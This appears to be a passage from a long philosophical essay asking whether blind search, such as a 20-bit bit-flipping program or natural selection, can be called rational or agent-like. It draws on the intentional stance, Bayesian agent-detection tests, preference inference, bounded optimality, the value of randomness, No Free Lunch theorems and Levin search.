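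So psychology gives line 1 some support. But the infants' test differs from line 1, partly because it doesn't involve beliefs or desires. Csibra therefore calls it the "teleological stance" to distinguish it from Dennett's. He and Gergely begin *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) by asking why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" gives a goal, while "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a state of mind. On their account, one-year-olds can manage with the first kind of answer.

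The infants' test also measures efficiency against the real obstacles, whatever the actor knows about them, so it is unfair to anyone who is searching. It would count the woman who tries her twenty keys one by one as inefficient, because the right key was in her hand all along. Her obstacle is ignorance, which an observer can't see as they would a block. Line 1 avoids this mistake by requiring the observer to know what information the system has. An observer who applied the infants' test to the 20-bit search would count all the wrong flips against the program, although it had no information that could have ruled them out.

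### Predicting the win without the moves

People also call a chess player brilliant when they can't judge his moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from this in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He has no idea what Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, will play next. He can only look for a good move himself, and he would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. Yudkowsky says that in believing Kasparov is the better player, he is predicting that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

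Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if they had set off from a different house. He only has to know that his friend wants to get him there and drives and knows the city well enough to do it. He calls processes that allow this kind of prediction "optimization processes", and mentions natural selection as a similar case, since nobody can predict the exact form of the next organism.

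If we recognise agents by predictable results, the 20-bit program looks like a fairly good candidate. An observer has 1 chance in 20 of guessing which bit it will flip next. But if any 10 of its bits start out wrong, it reaches the target within 150 trials about 99.5% of the time.

A reader of the essay objected that this standard is too easy to meet. Nobody can calculate how a pinball will bounce, yet everyone knows that it will end up in the hole at the bottom, so the standard would seem to count gravity as highly intelligent.

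One reply from other readers was that water under gravity never climbs a small rise to reach a longer descent on the other side. (Somebody brought up superfluids, which can creep over the side of a container, and somebody else answered that they never go to a higher energy state on the way.) Another was that the prediction about the pinball is really a prediction about its steps. Wherever the ball is, it tends to move down, so it keeps going until it can't. If you block the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas a driver who finds the road closed will take another road.

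A third reply was that the chances of each bounce are all we need to predict the ball, but the chances of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough, because we also need to know that he is trying to win. As stated, this is wrong, because someone who knew how likely Kasparov and his opponent were to make each move in every possible position could calculate his chance of winning without mentioning what he wants. Nobody has that knowledge, but we can use the fact that he is trying to win instead, which is much easier to learn. With the pinball, the facts about single bounces are the easier ones to learn. The difference is therefore practical, which is how Dennett would describe it.

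By most of these standards the 20-bit program is closer to the ball than to the driver. It never accepts a worse string in order to reach a better one later. On a harder problem it would stop at a local optimum, much as a ball gets stuck behind a faulty bumper. We can prove that it will reach the best string using only its chance of correcting a bit at each trial. Simulated annealing does accept worse solutions, and the lineage of digital organisms that lost NAND just before it gained EQU also got worse before it got better. But these setbacks occurred by chance rather than for the sake of a later improvement, and an improvement happened to be reachable from there.

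One commenter proposed a weaker criterion. He argued that an observer can recognise a control system, such as a thermostat, because its actions vary to suit the circumstances while the result stays the same. The 20-bit program meets this criterion, since the flips it keeps depend on which bits are wrong.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, faced Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experienced players thought a stone achieved too little so early in the game. Professional commentators suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now consider the move brilliant. DeepMind reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand.

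This is a problem for line 1, because the commentators met its conditions. They knew AlphaGo's goal, could see the same board, and were excellent players. A defender of line 1 could answer that they weren't competent enough, where "competent" means good enough to recognise a right step. The observer would then have to be at least as good as the system she is judging, and for a system that plays better than any human, there may be no such observer. We could instead decide from the result who had been competent, but then the result alone would determine whether the behaviour counted as rational.

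A step can look senseless because the system had no information about what would help, or because it predicted further ahead than the observer could. To tell these cases apart, the observer has to change the situation and watch again. If she secretly changes the target of the 20-bit search, the program will still flip each bit with probability 1/20, because its flips never depended on the target. If she moves a few stones on the Go board, AlphaGo will probably play somewhere else. This experiment applies the definition of blind variation, and she has to repeat it many times.

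An observer who judges only single steps will be wrong about AlphaGo. She may well be wrong about blind search too, because she will have dismissed it before seeing what happens to its failures.

### A test with Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a system. A "device" has a rule that maps what it has just seen and done to what it does next. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes one of the best available actions towards it. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules that the observer considers, and let $M_g$ be its probability if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals she considers. If she starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

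$$\Pr(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and makes some proportion of mistakes. The researchers steered the triangle along various paths and calculated how well each hypothesis predicted them. Their figures give these odds:

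| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | More than 250 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned to another | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

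The third path would score badly if we marked it step by step, because the triangle took nearly twice as long as it needed. The test still strongly favours an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule for reacting to walls would hardly ever have led the triangle there.

The odds for the fourth path depend on the assumption that an agent can change its mind about which balloon it wants. If agents have to stick to one goal, the same path gives odds of about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective and say it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

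The random path most resembles the trials of a blind search, and its 12 to 1 result is misleading. Both hypotheses predict the path badly, slightly worse than a fair four-sided die would. Because the test compares only those two hypotheses, the result shows only that one predicts the path less badly than the other.

This approach works well for systems like AlphaGo. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go at a high level by reacting to the board, without looking ahead, so in that sense it is a device. But describing it as one would mean listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes six words.

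### The same search, with and without its failures

We can apply a similar test to the 20-bit search, and the result depends on which steps we record. In an average run, the program starts with 10 wrong bits and makes 59 trials, keeping 10 of them.

Suppose first that the observer sees all the trials, and her agent hypothesis is that the program is a planner who knows the target. Such a planner would flip only bits that don't match the target, so a single flip of a matching bit refutes the hypothesis, and this run contains 49. She could instead assume that the planner makes mistakes at a steady rate. The best-fitting rate is 83%, but this hypothesis still predicts the run about thirty times worse than the hypothesis that all 20 positions are equally likely to be flipped at every trial. The program's error rate climbs from 50% to 95% as it gets closer to the target, which a steady rate can't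 explain.

Now suppose that someone deletes the rejected trials before she sees the record. What remains is 10 flips, each of which corrects a bit, in a straight line to the target. An unguided walk, meaning one that flips bits at random and keeps every flip, would do this with probability

$$\frac{10}{20} \times \frac{9}{20} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{10!}{20^{10}} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

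or about 3.5 in ten million. The planner would do it every time. If the observer started out undecided between them, the odds are now about 2.8 million to 1 for the planner.

The question in line 1 is whether the steps would seem rational to an observer. For the same run of the program, the answer changes from a clear no to an overwhelming yes when we change what counts as a step.

The 2.8 million shouldn't impress us too much, because the unguided walk is a weak alternative to compare against. A program that flips bits blindly and undoes its mistakes also produces a straight line in the edited record every time, because undoing a mistake removes it from that record. It also makes the corrections in random order, as a planner with no preference between them would. So an observer who sees only the accepted changes cannot tell a planner who knows the target from a blind searcher with a good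 test, and she needs to see the failures to do so. The complete record strongly favours the blind searcher with a test, because it shows mistakes being undone, while the planner would have made no mistakes and the unguided walk would have undone none.

Naturalists are mostly like an observer who sees a record with the failures removed. Living animals carry the changes that spread, while most of the variants that failed left no descendants or fossils. This may partly explain why Darwin's critics found it so hard to believe that nobody was choosing the changes.

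Like the thermostat, a blind searcher with a test is a borderline case between a device and an agent. Its rule is short ("flip a bit, and flip it back if the score drops"), and so is its goal ("get the highest score").

### Where to draw the line round a system

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this kind of dependence on the observer is unavoidable. They start from a standard definition of an agent as something that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to its circumstances in pursuit of that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these four conditions without first making a choice that facts about the system don't determine. They call the set of choices a reference frame.

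This is easiest to see with the boundary. A stick that someone uses to feel her way could be counted as part of her or not, and a learning program's boundary could include its random number generator or leave it out. The second condition draws on earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, who found that whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables go into the model. The condition about goals also leaves room for choice, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

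The two verdicts on the 20-bit search, for example, depend on where we draw the system's boundary. If we include only the part of the program that picks a bit to flip, the system doesn't adapt, because that part behaves the same way whatever the score. It does adapt if we also include the part that compares the scores. With evolution, we have even more options. We could draw the boundary round a single lineage of wolves or the whole population, or we could include the deer and the winters that determine which wolves survive.

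Abel and colleagues admit that their case is so far purely philosophical, with no formal proof. They argue persuasively that we need a frame, but their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is less convincing. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet the ground is a more useful frame than the sun for planning a train journey. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles should guide the choice, but suggest that Dennett's criterion of usefulness could be one.

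### One behaviour, many goals

The goal raises a further problem. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows exactly how a system would respond to any series of inputs. She may credit it with any goal and any beliefs about its surroundings, however false, provided that, given those beliefs, its behaviour makes success as likely as possible. They show that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, for instance that success is impossible whatever the system does.

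If a system's behaviour isn't random, an observer can always find an interpretation on which no other behaviour would be as good. For example, she can suppose the system believes that the smallest departure from what it does would permanently ruin its chances of achieving its goals. By the same method, she could interpret a rock as rational for lying still.

No goal can single out a random mixture of behaviours as the best option, because if the mixture is best, each behaviour in it must be just as good by itself. Suppose we attribute to the 20-bit program the goal of eventually reaching its target. A program that tests the bits in order from left to right would serve that goal equally well. There are exceptions for systems with limited abilities. In a well-known puzzle, a driver who can't remember whether he has already passed a junction does best by choosing at random.

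One might hope to weed out the silly interpretations by requiring the beliefs to change sensibly as new evidence comes in. McGregor and colleagues show that this doesn't work for systems without such limits. If an interpretation fits now, we can update it with a version of Bayes' rule and it will still fit later. (The oddity is that we have to update as if the system had also learned that it hasn't succeeded yet, since only in that case does it matter what it does next.)

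McGregor also worked on the test with the triangle and the balloons, and he and his colleagues say their result poses a challenge for it. If every system behaves like some agent, it is unclear how behaviour could reveal which systems really are agents. The earlier test avoids this problem by allowing only four goals. An observer who didn't limit the possible goals in advance would need a way to give far-fetched ones less weight, and McGregor and his colleagues say their framework doesn't yet provide one.

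The natural suggestion is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails as soon as we allow for irrationality. They split behaviour into two parts. A reward function $R$ describes what someone wants, and a planner $p$ describes how she turns what she wants into behaviour, with all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the result, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any $R$ at all, there is some $p$ that connects them. Three of the pairs that always fit are rather absurd:

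- She wants nothing, and would behave like this whatever she wanted.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann test whether simplicity would exclude the absurd pairs by measuring a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs add only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as any pair that fits can be. A sensible account of a real person is probably longer, because it would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate, and why it sways her less when she is buying wine. This last claim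 is a conjecture about human beings, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal reasons. For something as small as the 20-bit program, the sensible account is also very short.

Their other result is harder to avoid. If we reverse both parts of any account of what someone wants and how she pursues it, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. For example, Kasparov may want to win at chess and be superb at it, or he may want to lose and be terrible at losing. Likewise, the 20-bit program may be trying to get as many bits wrong as possible and doing it badly.

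This matters for line 1, which requires an observer who knows the system's goal. She can't read the goal off the behaviour, and if she is free to choose it, she can make any step look rational or irrational. Schachner and Carey (2013) note that when movements aren't an efficient means to a goal, people take this as evidence against that goal, but that people all over the world also watch dancing and rituals. The obvious explanation of dancing is that the dancer's goal is to make those movements. This is the second of the absurd pairs in the list, but it is a reasonable account of dancing.

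### Replies

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and how rational they are, and that we can't have learned these from observation alone. The infants' expectation of efficiency looks like a good example. The small circle in the first cartoon could simply have liked jumping, but the infants were still surprised when it jumped with nothing in its way.

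Engineers who write programs to infer people's goals have tried a similar assumption: people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose better options and that their mistakes are random. This rules out the reversed Kasparov, because random mistakes wouldn't make anyone lose that badly. The assumption works less well for people whose mistakes all go in the same direction. If someone failed to save money month after month, the program would infer that he didn't want to save.

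An observer can also intervene, as Gergely and his colleagues did when they took the block away, and Abel and colleagues cite work on how intervention can narrow down the possible goals. This helps if the observer can assume that the system is rational. If she can't, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, even watching it in many different situations may not settle the matter, because a planner can be arbitrarily odd in every one of them.

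Dennett's criterion of usefulness rules out some of the absurd pairs. For example, "It wants to do whatever it does" doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. But the reversed Kasparov is exactly as useful for prediction as the ordinary one. The only objection to him is that he requires us to reverse two things for no benefit. That is a weak reason to reject him, though it is hard to imagine anyone accepting him.

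Some of the most recent work looks for agency in the system itself rather than in an outside observer's interpretation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour can be a poor guide to internal processes, and that a definition should start from the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) prefers an account of how a system initiates its own actions to the intentional stance, partly because outside interpretations may vary with the observer. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), an outsider usually specifies a machine's goal in advance, whereas a living thing generates its own most basic goal, which is to stay viable.

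An observer who read the 20-bit program's code would find a random number generator, a score and a comparison. She would then know that the flips were blind, and would have little reason to think that the program was trying to get its bits wrong. If she examined an evolving population in the same way, she would find births, deaths and copying errors, but no explicit score.

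## Rational results, rational steps and rational procedures

Someone who reads a blind searcher's code and finds no reasoning in it will probably accept line 2 of the objection, that the searcher's steps aren't rational. But people also call things rational when nobody reasoned about them.

Inman Harvey, who evolves robot controllers at the University of Sussex, distinguishes two meanings of "rational" in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*. The word can refer to explicit reasoning, such as the thought engineers put into the curves of an aeroplane. Harvey believes only humans can reason this way, because it depends on language. The word can also describe something whose form suits its function as well as if somebody had reasoned it out. A dolphin's curves are close to the best shape for swimming, so they are rational in this "as-if" sense, which Harvey considers a metaphor. Evolution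 produced as-if rational designs long before anything could reason. Harvey suggests that reasoning itself arose because it was as-if rational for the way our ancestors lived.

Whether a design is rational in the as-if sense depends on what it is for. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to cross a crowded floor without hitting anything, and scores each candidate by how far it travels in a fixed time. Harvey warns that this scoring rule typically produces robots that spin rapidly in tight circles. Spinning earns a high score but doesn't get the robot across the floor.

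The objection is persuasive partly because it moves between Harvey's two meanings of "rational" and a third. If "rational" means "produced by explicit reasoning", line 2 is obviously true, since the 20-bit program only flips bits and compares scores. But line 1 is much too strict, because we don't think a driver any less rational for braking for a child without going through an argument first. If "rational" means "justified by the information at hand", line 1 is more plausible, but the absence of reasoning no longer proves line 2. If it means "well suited to the goal", the program's accepted changes easily count as rational.

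### Good decisions and good ways of deciding

*From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, draws a related distinction. A decision is substantively rational if it suits the person's goals in her circumstances, and procedurally rational if she reached it by suitable deliberation. Someone who finds the shortest route through twenty towns by throwing darts at a list has made a substantively rational choice by a bad procedure. Conversely, a doctor may order all the right tests and the patient may still die. Simon (1978) observed that economists had traditionally asked what people decide rather than how they decide it, and he wanted them to take more interest in how.

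Natural selection can't be procedurally rational in Simon's sense, because it doesn't deliberate. But we can also evaluate a procedure by how well it performs across the problems it encounters, whether or not it involves deliberation. So in a blind search we can judge the result, the individual steps, and the rule for choosing those steps.

The 20-bit program gets a perfect result. Given how little information it stores, each trial is also reasonable, including the ones that fail. The program has no reason to flip the seventh bit rather than the twelfth, but it has to flip something to make progress, and it can undo a mistake. Even near the end, when most flips fail, stopping would be worse. The weakness is in the procedure, which keeps no record of the positions it has already tested.

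A wolf population has no such way to undo a mistake. If a cub is born with a harmful mutation, the cub is harmed, and any benefit from trying new variants goes to the descendants of other wolves. Whether such a trial is justified depends on whose goal we consider, and it isn't justified by the cub's.

### Judging the program instead of its decisions

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), argue that we should judge the rationality of programs rather than of decisions. They reach this view after finding three other standards unsatisfactory.

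A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its information. No real agent can do this in a nontrivial environment, because working out the best action takes time. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program like this would choose the right move but might take $10^{50}$ times too long. A third standard asks an agent to choose the best amount and kind of thinking for each decision. That choice also takes thought, often more than the original decision, so it leads back to the regress that Mongin described.

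Their own standard is bounded optimality. Let $M$ be a machine, $L_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $V(l, M, E)$ the average utility that program $l$ achieves on that machine in a given set of environments $E$. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

which means the program with the highest value of $V$. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Most of them don't play chess at all, but at least one does better than or as well as every other against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. Nobody knows which program that is, but we know that it exists, so the standard never demands the impossible.

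The standard can favour a rule that gives worse answers. Suppose one rule takes 5 seconds to find an action worth 0.5, and another takes 7 seconds to find an action worth 0.7. If the deadline is at 6 seconds, the bounded-optimal program uses the first rule, because the second would not finish in time.

Blind search can count as rational under this approach. Russell and Subramanian judge a system by what it does, and they say explicitly that it doesn't matter whether it thinks. The utility function can belong to the designer, and the system needn't represent it. A blind searcher could therefore be bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine did better. The 20-bit program isn't bounded-optimal if its machine has enough memory to record which positions it has tried.

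The definition is hard to apply to natural selection. We would have to say which other "programs" a population of wolves could have run. Mutation rates vary between species and can themselves evolve, so some real alternatives exist, but nobody has a list of them. We would also have to specify $V$, and people disagree about whether evolution has a goal.

### A good policy with a bad first step

Suppose you can choose between two options in each of ten rounds. One always pays 0.6. The other always pays 1 or always pays 0, with even odds, and a single try will show which. If you never try the unknown option, you get 6.0 in total. If you try it in the first round and then stay with the better option, your average total is

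$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10 \times 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 9 \times 0.6) = 7.7$$

The first try looks like a mistake by itself, because its expected payoff is only 0.5 and you could have had 0.6. Half the time it pays nothing and you finish with 5.4, less than if you had never tried, so a good policy can look foolish even when judged on the whole game. The try is worthwhile because you can use its result to choose better in later rounds. It would be a mistake in a game of one round, but in a game of two rounds it raises the average total from 1.2 to 1.3.

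The problem is general. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) points out that an agent in an unknown environment must spend time exploring, so it can't follow the best policy from the start. It also shows that in some settings no agent can explore enough to learn the true environment and still achieve even a weak form of long-run optimality.

The objector can accept all of this. A competent observer who knows how many rounds remain will approve of the first try, so it passes the test in line 1. To see whether a blind search deserves the same approval, we can compare two more policies:

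| Policy | Average total |
|---|---|
| Never try the unknown option | 6.0 |
| Try it once, then stay with the better option | 7.7 |
| Pick at random in every round | 5.5 |
| Pick at random until the unknown option pays, then stay with it | 6.3 |

Picking at random in every round explores a lot, but it gives the worst total because the results never affect later choices. The last policy retains successes but keeps no record of failures, much like the 20-bit program. It does better than never trying the unknown option, but well below the policy that records both. If the unknown option yields nothing, a player using the last policy keeps trying it about every other round until the game ends.

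### Can a random step be rational?

*Why Be Random?* asks whether random behaviour is only a rough heuristic that leaves organisms and machines worse off, or has a deeper justification. It gives the example of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, which randomises its choice of moves to explore, even though the best policy in the game involves no randomness.

There is a very short argument that randomness can't help. Any random rule is equivalent to tossing all the coins in advance and then following whatever deterministic rule they pick out. Suppose this selects rule $i$ with probability $r_i$, and let $V_i$ be that rule's average score over a known distribution of problems. Then

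$$V_{\text{random}} = \sum_i r_i V_i$$

$$\le \left(\max_i V_i\right) \sum_i r_i = \max_i V_i$$

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so at least one deterministic rule does as well as the random one. Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) credits a short version of this argument to a reader, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson endorsed the same point in the comments on the essay.

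*Worse Than Random* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a lock with 160,000 combinations. Someone who enters 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it, while entering random combinations takes 160,000 tries on average. Random entry does better only because the first method is stupid, since it ignores that 0-0-0-0 has already failed. Going through the combinations in order takes every failed attempt into account and needs about 80,000 tries on average.

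On this view, natural selection gets its power from selection, not mutation. Yudkowsky points out that a programmer who is unhappy with a search program will adjust the probability of moving to each neighbouring candidate rather than look for a purer source of noise. The argument also covers simulated annealing, because for any known distribution of problems, some fixed sequence of swaps and acceptances does at least as well as the random one.

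This supports the objection less than it may seem to. The argument doesn't show that random steps are irrational, because the random rule may do as well as the best deterministic one. On the first trial of the 20-bit search, every position is equally promising, so choosing one at random is no worse than choosing any particular one.

### Opponents and unknown problems

The proof assumes that the distribution of problems is fixed and doesn't depend on the rule. This assumption can fail in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If your rule is deterministic and your opponent knows it, you will lose every round. If you toss your coin, you will win half the time whatever she does. Yudkowsky accepts such exceptions, with rock-paper-scissors as his example, but describes the random player as making everyone's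 intelligence useless rather than as playing well.

A principle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977 shows how this fits with the proof. For a finite set of problems and rules,

$$\min_R \max_x \, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(R, x)] = \max_D \min_A \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\text{cost}(A, x)]$$

On the left, you choose a randomised rule $R$ and then face the problem $x$ that is worst for it. On the right, you are given the hardest distribution of problems $D$ and choose the best deterministic rule $A$ for it. The two costs are equal. In matching pennies, with a cost of 1 for each loss, both are one half. The short proof applies to the right, where you know the distribution before you choose, but randomness is useful on the left because you have to choose first.

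Aaronson gave an example in which the difference is large. You have a string of $n$ bits, of which exactly a quarter are 1s, either all in the left half or all in the right half, and you have to find out which half. With 1,000 bits, any deterministic rule may have to look at 251 of them to be sure. If you pick bits at random, each one you pick has a one-in-four chance of being a 1, so you need only four picks on average, however the bits are arranged.

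Yudkowsky thought "worst case" was a misleading name for this. He wrote that it amounts to supposing the environment is a hostile superintelligence that can read everything in your mind except the random bits. If the 1s were scattered at random within their half, a deterministic rule that alternates between the two halves would also need about four looks on average. Aaronson replied that computer scientists plan for the worst because they don't presume to know which problems they will face, not because they believe the environment is hostile.

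Bad cases can also be common without anyone creating them on purpose. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, picks one item, divides the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and repeats the process on each part. If it always picks the first item, it takes 499,500 comparisons to sort a list of 1,000 items that is already in order, and people often sort such lists. Picking at random brings the average down to about 11,000. Always picking the middle item would also solve the problem with ordered lists, which supports Yudkowsky's view that knowing what goes wrong lets you design a better deterministic rule, although this approach depends on having that knowledge.

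Yudkowsky's main example shows that an algorithm with a better guarantee can perform worse. The weighted majority algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from several experts by siding with the greater total weight and halving the weight of every expert who turns out to be wrong. A randomised version follows each side with a probability proportional to its weight. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes ten mistakes, the standard proofs guarantee at most 33 mistakes for the ordinary version and an average of at most about 19 for the randomised one. Yet when a reader simulated both with independent experts, the randomised version made more mistakes on average, because it sometimes followed the side with less total weight.

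*The Power of Noise* (2014) sides with Aaronson and denies that the dispute is only about words. That seems right, because the two men agree about the mathematics but disagree about how often anyone knows the distribution well enough to use it.

Parasites adapt to whatever defences are common among their hosts, so unpredictable offspring can be an advantage, and some biologists explain sexual reproduction this way. This does not mean that mutations are random in order to outwit opponents.

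### When the better rule is out of reach

A deterministic rule that does better may take more computation to run. The left-to-right version of the 20-bit search needs about a third as many trials as the random version, so if keeping its place made each trial take more than about three times as much computation, the random version would use less overall. Yudkowsky also allows for this, saying that in practice using all our knowledge commonly takes more effort than it is worth.

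Even then, a searcher rarely needs true randomness. Wolfram Science's *Randomized algorithms* says that most such algorithms place few requirements on the random numbers they use, and that this is why programmers have so often been able to replace them with deterministic algorithms that are at least as efficient. For example, sample points spread evenly by a formula usually give a better estimate of an area than random points do. A search needs varied trials that take little effort to produce. Copying errors in DNA provide variation with almost no effort, since cells have to spend energy to prevent them.

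A particular searcher may also be unable to follow a better deterministic rule. Consider a machine with room for only the current 20-bit string and its score. A deterministic rule must always flip the same bit when the machine has the same string. If the flip is wrong, the machine undoes it, returns to the same string and repeats the flip forever. If 10 bits are wrong at the start, this happens on the first trial half the time. A random rule on the same machine reaches the target in about 59 trials. The short proof shows that a better deterministic rule exists, but that rule would be something like "flip bit 7, then bit 3, then bit 12", and the machine has no room to store its place in the list.

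A reader of *Worse Than Random* raised a similar problem for groups, in which many identical searchers work on the same puzzle and can't communicate. If they all follow the same deterministic rule, they all look in the same place. With a thousand searchers and a thousand places to look, they would cover one place in the first round, whereas by choosing at random they would cover about 632. Another reader suggested that each searcher could work out a different starting point from something unique to it, such as an identity number. That works for computers, but newly divided bacteria with identical genes don't have identity numbers.

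I think these cases are the best defence of random steps, because they need no opponent, and natural selection closely resembles them. It has no record of the variants it has tried and no way to assign different mutations to different cubs.

### No free lunch

How well a search rule performs depends on the problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that, averaged over all possible objective functions, all search rules that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well, by any measure based on the scores they find in a given number of trials.

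A small example shows why. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, so there are eight possible objective functions. If you test A and then B, you will find a 1 under six of the eight. If you instead test B when A scores 1 and C when A scores 0, you will still find a 1 under six of the eight. When all the functions count equally, A's score is no evidence about B's or C's, so using it to choose the next test doesn't help.

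On the same terms, a program that moved towards worse candidates would do as well as one that moved towards better ones, and so would a brilliant mathematician. The theorem therefore gives the objector no reason to rank reasoning above blind search.

The conclusion depends on giving every objective function equal weight, and almost all of these functions are chaotic. If strings of 20 bits can score any whole number from 0 to 20, the number of possible functions has about 1.4 million digits. Only about a million of these functions score a string by how many of its bits match some target. Under nearly all the rest, a string's score has no connection with the scores of strings that differ from it by one bit. Yudkowsky likewise argues that local search works only to the extent that good candidates tend to have good neighbours. They often do in nature. For example, a wolf with slightly longer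 legs usually runs about as well as its parents.

The theorem rules out calling any search rule rational without saying what problems it is for, but it doesn't show that evolution can't work. Keeping improvements is a good rule for smooth problems and pointless for chaotic ones. The programmer who wrote the 20-bit search chose the rule because they knew the problem was smooth, whereas nobody chose natural selection to suit the problems that wolves face. This difference is important if a rational procedure must fit its problems for a reason, but not if all that matters is how well the procedure does.

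### A blind search that is almost as fast as possible

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that is blind to an extreme degree and, in one sense, nearly perfect. It works on any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The search runs every possible program side by side and checks whatever each one prints. A program that is $l$ bits long gets a share $2^{-l}$ of the running time, so shorter programs get more. (The shares add up to no more than 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another.)

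If some program of length $l$ would solve the problem in $t$ steps, including the check, Levin's search solves it in about

$$2^l \, t$$

steps, because by then that program has had its $t$ steps. The factor $2^l$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem. As the numbers to be factored get longer, Levin's search therefore slows down only in proportion to the fastest program there is, even if nobody has discovered that program.

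A procedure can be excellent even when almost all of its trials are senseless. The search gives programs time according to their length, whether or not they have anything to do with factoring, so almost everything it tries is gibberish. Yet no program beats it by more than a constant factor, a difference that computer scientists often ignore when they compare methods.

The constant can be very large. It is 1,024 for a program of 10 bits and about $10^{30}$ for a program of 100 bits, which is about as long as a dozen characters of text. If a 100-bit program could solve a problem in a billionth of a second, Levin's search would take around 40 trillion years. The search would therefore fail by the standard of bounded optimality for nearly any practical purpose, because that standard counts the actual time on an actual machine. Evolution also differs from Levin's search because it builds on partial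 successes, whereas Levin's search makes no use of near misses and starts from nothing on every new problem.

### Learning which advice to trust

Levin's search requires a way to check answers. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer (2023) consider decisions that depend on facts too hard to compute. In one example, the first option pays 0.6 for certain and the second pays the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Standard decision theory requires working out the digit and taking the better option, but nobody can compute it in practice. The sensible choice is the 0.6, because as far as anyone can tell the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

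Even that simple judgement breaks the laws of probability, because the digit is a mathematical fact and should have a probability of exactly 0 or 1. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains more generally that we can't expect estimates made with limited computing power to obey these laws, because obeying them takes computation.

Oesterheld and colleagues look at an agent that faces a long series of such decisions. It has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a payoff. The agent also makes its own estimate of what it will earn. It counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

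- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than what it earns.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent keeps testing it, and the hypothesis falls short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

They show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the payoff it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that predicts 0.9 from the digits of π loses 0.4 on average each time it wins, so it soon can't afford to bid. One that recommends the sure 0.6 and predicts 0.6 breaks even every time. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even a bad one eventually gets another chance.

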